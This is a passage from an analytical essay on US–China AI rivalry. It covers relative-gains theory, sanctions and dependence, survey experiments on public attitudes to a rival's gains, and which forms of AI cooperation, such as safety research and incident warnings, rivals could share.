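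Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system most international banks use. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained its data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

If most companies in the world ran their business on American AI services, the US government might be able to observe some of what they did or cut them off. Open-weight models make both harder. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it on its own computers whatever the Chinese government decides, and doesn't have to send its data to China. It may still depend on others for the next version, and it needs chips to run the model.

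A country that is cut off from a rival's AI suffers an absolute loss, and the size of the danger depends much more on how hard the product is to replace than on who gained more from the original deal. Suppose using a rival's AI service is worth 10 a year more to a country than using its own, but suddenly losing it would do 60 in damage. If the chance of a cut-off is 10% a year, the expected loss is 6, which leaves an expected net gain of 4. If the country can halve the damage by spending 1 a year on a backup, the net gain rises to 6. Without a backup, refusing the service makes sense only if the chance of a cut-off is above about 17% a year.

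In 2010, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, China interrupted exports to Japan of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Prices rose sharply, but new mines opened elsewhere and manufacturers found ways to use less. Over the following decade, Japan cut China's share of its rare earth supply from about 90% to about 60%. The United States and China have since used similar supply bottlenecks against each other, which suggests that neither thinks nuclear deterrence protects its supply chains.

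### Pressure short of war

Economic pressure on a nuclear power also has a limit. Lombard argues that an embargo severe enough to threaten a nuclear state's survival would be much like a nuclear attack on it, so a rival has to choose measures that hurt without going that far. He quotes Aaron Friedberg, a specialist on economics and security, who predicted in 1991 that governments would come to treat their exposure to economic pressure as a security problem.

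Russia's experience shows how much other countries can harm a nuclear power without conquering it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted its purchases of advanced technology. Russia had the world's largest nuclear arsenal but did not use it to make them stop. The sanctions did not end the war, however, and the Russian economy shrank by only a percent or two in 2022 before growing again in 2023.

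Sanctions seldom make governments give up anything they care about strongly. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott counted 40 successes among 115 cases in the twentieth century. Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and accepted only 5 as successes. A country that fell behind in AI would therefore have more reason to fear becoming poorer than being forced to obey its rival.

That harm is absolute, but a country's relative size affects how easily others can inflict it. If two countries trade and one economy is five times larger, losing that trade costs the smaller one about five times as large a share of its income. The smaller country can still resist if it controls something the larger one needs.

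### Influence at home and over the rules

The Toshiba affair showed how dependence can affect domestic politics. A subsidiary of the Japanese company had made a sale that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarines, and some members of Congress wanted to ban all Toshiba products. American companies that relied on Toshiba's components joined it in lobbying against the ban. In 1988, Congress passed a law that banned imports from the subsidiary but barred the parent company only from selling to the US government.

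AI could influence politics more directly, because people increasingly ask it about public affairs. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, and repeating a narrative may not persuade anyone. The Chinese Communist Party worries that American models could weaken its control over public discussion, for example by answering questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings, so it keeps them out and accepts the economic cost.

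Both governments would regard foreign interference as an absolute harm, and a rival does not need a larger economy to attempt it. Russia interfered in the 2016 American election with an economy less than a tenth the size of America's. Limiting China's growth would therefore do little to protect American elections. Rules on how political information reaches voters would address the danger more directly.

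Influence over international rules depends much more on relative position. In hegemonic stability theory, as a chapter from NDU Press (2020) describes it, a dominant state writes rules that favour its own ideology and policies, though those rules can also make cooperation easier for others. If China gains influence over the rules for military AI, the United States probably loses some, even if both countries become richer.

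The Washington think tank CNAS argues in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) that this is worth worrying about. It expects AI to affect how states fight, govern and alter human genes, and says China has been quicker to build AI tools for authoritarian government. These tools have a large captive market in China, and Chinese companies increasingly sell them abroad. CNAS considers cooperation on such matters unlikely, and fears that if the two countries were nearly equal, they would lower their ethical standards to compete. It therefore wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible.

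The danger of lower standards is real, but it could also arise when one country is trying to extend its lead and the other is trying to catch up. A large lead might also give Washington less control over the rules than CNAS hopes. CNAS says that less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield, which has limited the influence of both leading powers. Falling behind would still mean losing some influence, which matters to a government that cares about how other countries use AI.

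### What this does to the 10-and-20 deal

A country can subtract many of these harms from its own gains. Suppose the United States expects to gain 10 from the deal, but to lose 4 in profits from an industry that would move to China and 2 from greater exposure to Chinese pressure. Its net gain is 4. A US government that cares only about absolute gains should still sign, even though China gains 20.

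If officials subtract the 6 and also refuse because China gains more, they may be counting the same harm twice. In Grieco's formula, V should already include lost profits and the expected harm from coercion. k should cover only harms that come from the gap itself, such as less influence over international rules. A government that cannot estimate all these harms separately might use a high k to account for them roughly, but it would then also reject deals in areas such as drug safety, where few of them arise.

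### Richer but with a smaller share

Before the Second World War, states usually became great powers by conquest. The Asan Forum's *Economic Priorities and Geopolitical Advantages* describes how fast growth changed this. The British Empire had rested on an economy that grew by about 2% a year, and post-war Japan showed that 10% was possible. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in just over seven years at 10%.

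Now suppose that AI lets one of two equal economies grow by 30% a year and the other by 10%.

| | Start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster economy | 100 | 1,379 |
| Slower economy | 100 | 259 |
| Slower economy's share of joint output | 50% | 16% |

The slower country is 2.6 times as rich as before, and its people could have much better medicine, housing and education. If it had refused the technology to protect its share, and both economies had then grown by 5% a year, it would have kept its 50% share but become only 1.63 times as rich. Its income would have been more than a third lower than it is with the technology.

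The slower-growing country's smaller share of income would matter for things that do not grow with the world economy. Suppose the two countries together buy 100 tonnes of a scarce metal a year, and each spends the same fraction of its income on it. The slower country would get 50 tonnes at the start and 16 after ten years. It would get less of the metal because its rival had grown faster. The same applies to influence over a third country that sells a port or a vote to the highest bidder.

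If the faster country spent 2% of its output on its military, the slower one would have to spend almost 11% to match it. Defending a distant ally or contesting the sea around Taiwan might require matching that spending, though nuclear deterrence does not.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The example assumes that one country keeps growing faster for ten years, and there has to be a reason for that. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, addressed this in 2025 by asking whether a country that led in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. If all economies grow at the same steady rate, a leader stays the same proportion ahead. But if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger, even a small early lead can become enormous.

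For example, suppose two economies each grow at 10% a year at size 100, 20% at size 200, and so on. One starts at 120 and the other at 100.

| | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 100 | 55% |
| After 5 years | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| After 8 years | 3,000 | 500 | 86% |

A few months later, the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so the formula must break down before then. Factories, power stations and mines take time to build, and a country runs short of land and minerals at home. Countries that own what the leader lacks can charge more for it, which gives them part of the gain. Davidson also considers whether the leader could get around this limit by claiming resources in space before anyone else can.

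The result also requires that technology not spread. If each country's growth depends on what both know, they grow at the same rate and the larger economy stays only 20% ahead. So far, AI techniques have spread quickly. If China's whole economy followed the same path as America's with the 93-day delay that Raschka found for open-weight models, and both grew by 30% a year, the United States would be about 7% ahead. It would be 19% ahead if both doubled every year, and 80% ahead if both grew tenfold every year. The delay for a whole economy could be longer than for models, because factories are harder to copy than software. Still, one country could leave the other far behind only if growth were extraordinary or the lag became much longer than a few months.

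Falling far behind a rival in total output would be much more dangerous than losing an industry, because nuclear deterrence might eventually fail. A country with fifty times its rival's output could search for submarines and build interceptors on a scale that the rival could not counter. Losing income share would then matter because the smaller country would again have to fear attack. If the larger country's output were only two or five times greater, a competent nuclear power would have much more room to protect itself.

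A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments will accept a high risk of catastrophe in the race to AGI because they regard coming second as the loss of their sovereignty, so mutual assured destruction no longer restrains them. Some officials may believe this. But if both countries' second-strike forces survive, the one that comes second loses influence and potential income but still governs itself. It would therefore have far less reason to release an unsafe system to avoid coming second.

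### When holding a rival back creates the danger

Trying to stop a rival's economic growth might make it dangerous, even if growth alone does not. Monteiro (2014) developed this argument in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* for a world in which the United States was the only superpower. He concluded that to keep its military lead, Washington should remain engaged abroad and accommodate the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China.

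His reasoning builds on the nuclear revolution. A rising power with a secure arsenal has little to gain from a military challenge as long as it can keep getting richer under the existing arrangements. If the leading state tries to hold back the rising power's economy, the rising power may fear for its long-term position and decide to challenge those arrangements by force.

Suppose China could free itself from American restrictions by spending 30 on a military build-up. If it loses only 10 from the restrictions, it will put up with them. If it loses 50, it is better off building up its forces. Washington would then face a threat it had helped create, and would also have given up its own gains from trade.

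Shifrinson (2020), in *Neo-Primacy and the Pitfalls of US Strategy toward China*, describes the opposite approach. After the Cold War, supporters of primacy wanted to stop new rivals from emerging. Supporters of what he calls neo-primacy believe China has already endangered or ended the American lead, and want to reverse the trend, partly by undercutting China's gains where necessary. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours a smaller American military role, argues that primacy creates the threats from other states that it is supposed to prevent. Monteiro would not go that far, since he wants the United States to keep its military lead, although he expects this to involve it in frequent wars.

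China's record only partly supports his argument. After it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 with American approval, its economy grew very quickly and it did not attack a major power. It also kept military spending below 2% of GDP, by the usual independent estimates, but the economy grew so fast that this was enough to pay for a much larger navy and a large missile force. Beijing also wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with protecting its growth, and accommodation would not remove those reasons.

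Accommodation also faces the commitment problem that Powell identified, since an American government might accommodate China's growth for twenty years and then face larger demands. Secure nuclear arsenals limit what China could demand, which makes accommodation safer than it would have been for Britain facing Germany before 1914. But they limit demands over the South China Sea much less than demands over California.

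Monteiro recommends keeping a military lead while letting the rival's economy grow. AI makes this advice harder to follow because the same general-purpose chip can train a targeting system, help a hospital read scans or help a factory run its machines. Washington can refuse to share software for finding submarines without doing much harm to Chinese living standards. If it withholds general-purpose chips, American officials may sincerely believe they are denying China only a weapon, while Chinese officials see an attempt to keep their country poor.

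## Would people mind a rival's larger gain even if it posed no threat?

Secure deterrence can ease concern about relative gains only if the concern comes from fear of attack. People may also dislike seeing another country do better than their own, even if it poses no threat. Grieco's k would then reflect both fear of attack and a desire to be ahead, and a secure arsenal would reduce only the part due to fear. It is hard to separate the two using Cold War evidence, because the superpowers threatened each other and competed for prestige at the same time. Experiments can separate them because researchers choose what each participant reads.

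### How to separate danger from a taste for being ahead

Suppose researchers randomly divide Americans into four groups. Everyone reads about an AI deal that would bring the United States 10. Half read that China would also gain 10, and half that it would gain 20. Within each half, some read that neither country could ever destroy the other's nuclear forces, and the rest read that this was in doubt. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

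| | Support if China gains 10 | Support if China gains 20 | Fall in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence in doubt | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Deterrence secure | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

China's larger gain reduces support for the deal by 30 points when people have reason to feel unsafe and by 10 points when they don't. Danger would therefore explain 20 of the 30 points. If support fell by 30 points in both cases, danger would explain none of the drop.

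No published study seems to have directly tested whether people would mind a rival's larger gain if it posed no threat. The existing experiments are mostly about trade, and they either change who the partner is or use groups that could not threaten each other.

### Paying to hold somebody back

An Eastern European folk tale describes a pure dislike of a rival's larger gain. God offers a peasant, Vladimir, anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. In Grieco's formula, Vladimir loses 1 and Ivan loses 2, so the wish makes sense only if k is above 1, the same condition under which the United States would turn down the 10-and-20 deal.

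In *Groupy and Not Groupy Behavior*, Kranton and colleagues (2018) asked participants to allocate income to themselves and others. Some gave up their own money to reduce the income of a person in another group, both when the groups were political and when they were "minimal", meaning based on trivial distinctions. Participants could not attack one another, so fear of attack cannot explain the choice.

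People may mind a rival's gain more because they fear falling behind than because they want to win. In *Relative Deprivation and Intergroup Competition*, Halevy and colleagues (2010) drew this conclusion after observing destructive competition that made groups more equal but left less for everyone together. These experiments used only small amounts of real money, though, and a student who pays a little to spite a stranger might not give up a tenth of the national income to spite China.

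### Americans and unnamed trading partners

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested a much larger and more representative group. In December 2013 they asked 2,350 Americans about a trade policy that would affect jobs in the United States and in an unnamed partner country. Some participants read that both countries would gain jobs, some that only the United States would, and some that the United States would lose jobs while the partner gained them.

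In the two versions where Americans gained jobs, support averaged 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale, so whether the partner gained or lost made no difference on average. What happened to Americans mattered a great deal, with support 69% higher when the United States gained jobs. When one American would lose a job so that 1,000 foreigners could gain one, 78% of participants were opposed. This pattern looks like concern for absolute gains.

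But the average combines two groups with opposite preferences. Two months earlier, the same people had answered questions measuring social dominance orientation, the psychological term for preferring hierarchy to equality between groups. Those below the median liked the policy more when both countries gained, while those above it liked the policy more when the partner lost. In Grieco's terms, some Americans have a positive k and others a negative one, and the two nearly cancel out in the average.

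People who thought of trade as zero-sum also preferred the partner to lose. About half of the sample believed that trade helped other countries' employment and hurt America's. Participants thought the United States gained less when the partner also gained, although the American gain was the same in both versions. They may have doubted the stated figures and suspected that foreign gains come at America's expense, so their answers may reflect worry about an absolute loss rather than a desire to be ahead.

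Zero-sum beliefs can change. Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026), in *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, prompted people in Britain to think of social and economic life in general as zero-sum. This made them less supportive of redistribution to other countries, even though the prompt didn't mention redistribution. How officials describe an AI deal could therefore affect how much the public minds China's share.

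Another problem with Mutz and Kim's comparison is that a policy that eliminates foreign jobs puts the United States further ahead but also hurts people. Participants who liked the lead may have disliked the harm. A cleaner test would let both countries gain and change only which one gains more.

### When the rival is China

Two political scientists tested this in August 2018, early in the US–China trade war. They told Americans that removing import limits would benefit both the US and another country, which was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Half of the participants also read that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more. This lowered support for removing the limits by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when the other country was China, and by 0.29 points when it was Country X.

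The 0.29 cannot simply be attributed to a general dislike of being outdone and the other 0.42 to danger from China, because a participant can dislike China without being afraid of it, or fear for American industry without expecting a war. The 0.42 is also uncertain. About 850 people took part in this half of the study, and based on the published significance levels, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

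The other half of the study makes it less plausible that people simply like being ahead. In this half, the United States would impose import limits that helped Americans and hurt the other country. Some participants also read that the foreign losses would be greater than the American gains, which implies a larger American lead. Their support fell by 0.80 when the other country was Country X and by 0.57 when it was China, whereas Grieco's formula, with k above zero, predicts a rise. Many explained that they did not want to make foreigners suffer.

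Earlier research also suggests that the partner's identity matters, though not obviously because of military danger. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) found that people's concern for relative gains depended on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Some used a different rule, such as fair shares, and others sought relative gains when there was something to win but absolute gains when they faced losses. In one experiment, Rousseau asked students at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia about an agreement with small gains for the United States and major gains for another country. They were more willing to accept it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads and Japan was an ally with none, so these answers fit economic competition better than the ability to destroy American cities.

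In 2001, Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro reported results closer to what realism predicts. Their participants were most eager to restrict trade when the United States would gain less than a partner that was both rich and an enemy. Here too, the word "enemy" may have made people feel hostile as well as unsafe.

### Falling behind and getting ahead

Brutger and Rathbun (2021), in *Fair Share?*, asked whether Americans judge unequal trade deals by fairness, and if so whether they apply that standard to both sides. An earlier draft, *Fair Play?* (2020), describes two experiments from late 2017. In one, with 3,136 participants, the researchers varied how far each country cut its tariffs. In the other, with 3,201, they varied the trade balance and how productive each country's workers were, to see whether people would accept a larger share for the side that had earned it.

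They found what they call asymmetric fairness. Americans objected more strongly to a deal that left the United States behind than to one that left the other country behind, but they did not regard an American advantage as especially fair either. This suggests a different formula from Grieco's. Suppose people subtract half of the gap when their country is behind and a tenth of it when their country is ahead. The 10-and-20 deal is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 to Americans and 20 − 1 = 19 to the Chinese. With Grieco's formula and a k of 0.5, it would be worth 25 to the Chinese, because that formula assumes they would enjoy the lead, whereas the evidence about fairness suggests they would only tolerate it.

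People also differ in what they mean by fair. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) distinguishes equality, in which everyone gets the same, from equity, in which people get what they have earned. People who care about equality tend to support policies that raise joint gains, including free trade, while those who care about equity tend to support policies that put their own country ahead, including protectionism. Calling an AI agreement with China "fair" could therefore persuade some of the public but put off others.

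American presidents have usually explained fair trade in terms of treatment, such as whether foreign markets are open to American goods. The 2020 draft counted 96 such explanations of fair trade since 1948. Of these, 88 were about treatment, and three complained only about an unequal balance of trade. If the public thinks the same way, it may mind China's 20 much less when both countries have followed the same rules.

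### What Chinese respondents say

In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) ran the same experiment on 1,900 people in the United States and 2,494 in China in the winter of 2020–21. Participants rated a trade agreement with another country from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Before rating it, some saw a forecast of the two countries' economic output up to 2030, in which their own country either pulled ahead or was overtaken.

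| Forecast | Average support, United States | Average support, China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Own country overtaken by an unnamed one | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| United States overtaken by China | 0.1 | about 0.6 |

Learning that their own country would pull ahead of an unnamed one made no clear difference in either sample. Here too, people seem to mind losing a lead more than they value extending one.

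Nguyen and colleagues describe the American results as falls of 43% and 86%, which makes drops of 0.3 and 0.6 points sound larger than they are. Zero on this scale means indifference, so if support had started at 0.1, a drop of 0.3 would have been a fall of 300%. On a scale four points wide, the drops are noticeable but moderate, and the average American who saw the China forecast was roughly neutral about the agreement. The averages also leave out the 27% of Americans who answered "don't know".

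The Chinese sample shows why naming the rival makes the results harder to interpret. Some Chinese participants read that China would overtake the United States and that the agreement would be with the United States. A concern about relative gains would have given them no reason to object, but they were the least supportive of all the Chinese groups, 28% below those who saw no forecast. They probably disliked making an agreement with the United States during a trade war. Similar hostility could explain why Americans reacted more strongly to China than to an unnamed country.

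The forecast does not separate concern about danger from concern about rank either, because a country with a larger economy can also buy a larger navy. In a pilot study, the researchers tried separate versions about economic and military power, but dropped the military one to keep the remaining groups large enough.

Both publics remain willing to cooperate despite their hostility. In more recent paired experiments on the trade war, researchers asked Americans and Chinese how their government should respond if the other cut its tariffs. Cutting tariffs in return won approval from 67–72% of Americans and 77–84% of Chinese, whether the cut was smaller than the other side's, equal to it or larger. Both publics preferred even the largest cut to doing nothing, although doing nothing would have kept the whole benefit of the other side's cut for their own country. They reacted badly when their own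 government cut first and the other side made a smaller cut in return. That looks more like resentment of being taken advantage of than a desire for the larger share.

Others oppose cooperation on any terms. *Trade as a Foreign Policy Issue* surveyed people in three countries and found that a significant share rejected trade cooperation with China or Russia whatever those countries did in return. An agreement that gave the United States the larger gain would do little to win such people over.

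### From the public to leaders

None of these experiments was about AI, and most survey participants are not officials who negotiate with China. They choose between imaginary payoffs in a few minutes, without advisers or real consequences. Leaders may also know more about how secure their arsenals are, though they can be wrong.

Some evidence still suggests that leaders care about rank. In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon ran an experiment with political and military leaders and found that those who feared losing status were more inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. Concern for status can therefore distort experienced people's judgement, but the experiment didn't measure how much they value being first. In *Fair Is Fair* (2015), Kertzer and Rathbun combined a laboratory bargaining game with archival research on British,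 French and German diplomacy between the world wars. They started from the premise that some people care more than others about what the other side gets, which presumably applies to diplomats too. If so, k could change with a new government even if the military balance stayed the same.

The public can also influence leaders. In one experiment, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it. China's government cannot be voted out, but it consulted the public in 2018 about how to respond to American tariffs. An AI agreement that gave the other country more could therefore hurt leaders politically even if every official involved thought it was safe.

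### The missing experiment

The four-group design at the start of this section would show whether secure deterrence makes people mind China's gain less. It could also estimate k if China's gain stayed at 20 and the American gain varied from person to person. If half of the participants accept the deal once the United States gains 10 when deterrence is in doubt, the typical k is 10/(20 − 10), or 1. If half accept it at 4 when deterrence is secure, the typical k falls to 4/(20 − 4), or 0.25, which would mean that danger accounts for three-quarters of the concern.

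The remaining 0.25 might still come from fear of losing jobs or of depending on Chinese technology. Another group could read that deterrence is secure and that China's extra gain would cost Americans no jobs, income or influence. Any aversion left in that group would be the best available measure of a dislike of being outdone. Chinese participants would need a matching version in which the United States gained more.

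The study would have to be fairly large. To detect a difference of 0.42 reliably, the 2018 experiment would have needed about 2,600 people in its comparison of China with Country X, about three times as many as it had. A smaller version with officials and military officers in both countries would be more informative about policy, but much harder to arrange, especially in China. The researchers would also have to ask participants afterwards whether they believed what they had read about the arsenals. If some participants doubted that deterrence was secure, the experiment would underestimate how much secure deterrence matters.

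## Which forms of AI cooperation bring large joint gains, and can unequal shares be evened out?

A government's sensitivity to relative gains matters only when a deal's gains are unequal. If an AI agreement would bring the United States and China gains of 10 each, Grieco's formula gives both a value of 10, whatever their sensitivity k. Two suspicious governments might therefore start with cooperation whose gains are large and nearly even. The table sorts the main possibilities by rough judgement, because nobody has measured the gains from most of them.

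| Form of cooperation | Joint gain | Who would probably gain more |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in chips, models and services | Large | The buyer of whatever is hardest to replace, which for advanced chips is China |
| Joint science | Moderate, and slow to arrive | Often the country that knew less at the start |
| Safety research | Possibly very large | Nearly even, unless it also makes models more capable |
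| Incident warnings | Small in most years, large in a crisis | Nearly even |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists | Possibly very large | Even in safety, but China pays more if companies must stop publishing some models |
| Limits on the pace of development | Possibly the largest | Even in safety, but the follower gets time to catch up |

### What is trade in AI worth?

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* models the world economy in 2040 with and without AI. According to the WTO's summary, AI could make world trade 34–37% larger. eTrade for all, a partnership of international organisations, gives the report's estimate of the increase in world output as 12–13%. The trade estimate assumes that AI will lower the cost of trading, create new services to sell abroad, and raise productivity most in industries that trade a lot. The range reflects different assumptions about how far poorer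 countries catch up.

These figures do not measure the gain from a US–China deal, because much of the extra output would arrive even if each country used only its own AI. An increase of 12–13% by 2040 is less than 1% a year, which would be far too low if AI came to do most of the work people do now.

Estimates of the cost of separation come closer to measuring what a deal would save. In 2023, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that splitting world trade into blocs would eventually cost between 0.2% and 7% of world output. The low figure is for mild barriers and buyers who easily find new suppliers, and the high one is for severe barriers and costly adjustment. Some countries could lose 8–12% of their output if technology also stopped spreading between the blocs. These estimates cover trade and technology in general, so AI accounts for only part of the losses.

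A government worried about relative gains would care more about the split than the total. In 2022 the economists Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers modelled a world divided into American and Chinese blocs and found that poorer countries would lose most, because they learn from the goods they import from richer ones. By that reasoning, China would gain more than the United States from keeping trade open. If open trade in AI were worth 2% of national income to the United States and 4% to China, and the two economies were the same size, Washington would refuse once k passed 1, as with the 10-and-20 deal. That threshold depends only on the ratio of the gains, so agreement on the total would not settle whether to keep trade open.

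Trade figures can also mislead because they measure sales rather than joint gains. eTrade for all reports that world trade in the goods AI depends on, such as raw materials and chips, came to $2.3 trillion in 2023. If a company pays 100 for a chip that cost 80 to make and is worth 150 to it, the joint gain is 70, of which the buyer gets 50. The chip may then help the buyer develop its next product, and Matthews thought this kind of cumulative gain mattered most. A subscription to an AI service, by contrast, stops helping the buyer when the seller ends it.

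Joint science can also bring gains that are hard to divide in advance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that rivals pool money for projects such as the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, though ITER is nine years behind schedule. In AI, American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The laboratory helped to train a generation of Chinese researchers, while American companies built on its results, so it would be hard to say which country gained more.

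### Averting a shared catastrophe

A deal that makes a shared disaster less likely can benefit both sides equally. Suppose an AI safety agreement cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the accident would mean a loss of 500 for each country. The agreement then saves each an expected 5. Each values it at 5 − k(5 − 5), which is 5, so even a government that cares a great deal about its rival's gains should sign.

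*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why limiting the pace of AI development could make everyone safer. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. But a slowdown also gives the follower time to catch up. If that shifts an even split of 5 each by 2 in the follower's favor, the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 7. The leader then values the deal at 3 − 4k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap between them, and refuses once k exceeds 0.75.

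Larger benefits help here because the shared gain grows while the amount that changes hands stays at 2. They didn't help in the 10-and-20 deal as long as both sides' gains grew in proportion.

| Saved by each side | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Leader refuses once k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 18 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 48 | 52 | 12 |

The two governments may well disagree about which row describes their situation. If the leader thinks a slowdown would reduce the chance of disaster by only 0.3 percentage points, it expects to save 1.5 and lose 2, so it will refuse even if k is zero. Its refusal would look like concern for relative gains, when the two governments actually disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

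### Would a selfish government hold back?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They describe their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma, then change its payoffs in three steps.

| | Each side if both hold back | Each side if both race | Lone racer | Side that holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
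| Racing is more dangerous than that | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the first two rows, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In the third, racing alone is no better than holding back together. One reason to lower the lone racer's payoff is that a small lead may not be decisive. Another is that a large lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage its training. The last row is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same, and by racing if it expects the other to race.

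The problem then is trust. With the payoffs in the last row, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. That assumes governments count only their own gains. If they also care about relative gains, with k at 0.5, the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 4.5 and the payoff of the side left behind falls from 0 to −1.5. A government should then hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will is above 83%. Once k passes about 0.67, racing against a rival that holds back beats cooperating with it, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

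Secure deterrence could make holding back much less risky. The payoff of 0 for holding back alone reflects the fear that the winner could dominate the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that losing would be far less frightening if AI did not make such domination possible. If a secure arsenal raised that payoff from 0 to 2, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, as long as k was below 1.

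Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the payoffs beyond their order, so these thresholds are only illustrations. The final step, from 3 to 5, is the easiest to dispute because it depends on agreements that both sides can check and enforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing such an agreement, which leaves the case for a workable alternative weaker than the case that racing is dangerous.

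### Terrorists and early warnings

Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists looks like an easy subject for agreement, though the costs could be unequal. Neither government wants a small group to get help making a biological weapon, and Fearon considers the spread of such weapons a greater danger from AGI than a disarming strike. But Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If an agreement saved each side 5 but cost Chinese companies 2 in business that went to American ones, the United States would get 7 and China 3. China would then refuse once k passed 0.75.

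Sharing early warnings requires less of each country. Suppose an AI system spread out of control once every 20 years and did 100 units of damage to each country, and that a prompt warning would halve the damage. A warning system would then be worth 2.5 units a year to each side. The governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident and who should hear about it, and the dialogue they agreed to in September 2026 would be a natural place to discuss this. They might still hide an incident that embarrassed them or exposed a weakness.

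A small gap in gains does not guarantee cooperation. The United States and China also share an interest in keeping nuclear material from terrorists, and ten years ago they opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. The formula does not explain this well, because general hostility probably did more to disrupt the cooperation than any calculation about who was gaining more.

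### Which safety research could rivals share?

Safety research can help a rival in ways its sponsors do not intend. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them better behaved but also much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks for a government that works with a rival. The research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in shared software.

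They then compare four areas of research and judge two easier to share. One is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or the computers that run it. Inspectors who confirm that a company trained a model on a particular dataset learn less than inspectors free to find out what data it used. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let members photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The two countries could make hidden flaws harder to plant by publishing the code for their checking tools and paying outsiders to find mistakes.

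The other is writing shared protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident or general standards for protecting a model from theft. These mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. They can still favour one side, because governments and companies try to get their own practices adopted as the international standard.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a more capable model. Evaluation, the testing of what models can do, is harder to share when the tests concern weapons or hacking. Anyone who wants a model that can help make a weapon could use a good test of that ability to measure their progress. The methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model can also help a rival improve its own models. For example, asking models to think step by step greatly improved their scores on many tasks,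 and developers later built the idea into their products. Tests for false or biased answers would give away much less.

Bucknall and colleagues rank kinds of research by how safely rivals could share them. They did not try to measure the benefits of each kind, so the safest to share may not be those that would reduce the danger most. For example, an agreed definition of an incident is easy to share but will not prevent incidents. Verification looks more valuable because many larger agreements would depend on it.

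### What the United States told nuclear rivals

American governments faced a similar choice over permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so helping the Soviet Union lock its weapons made the United States safer too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

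In the 1990s, China asked for help with such locks and the United States refused, partly because officials feared that explaining them would teach China too much about American warheads. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States shared or withheld nuclear safety technology. He argued that a state can share a simple device by describing it in outline, but sharing a complicated one takes long, close contact between experts, which requires more trust and risks revealing more.

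The comparison suggests sharing simple AI safety measures early, before they come to involve each side's most sensitive systems. The advice to test a model for dangerous abilities before release can be stated in a sentence, but an effective method for keeping control of a very capable model may depend on details of how its developer built it.

### Does any cooperation help the follower?

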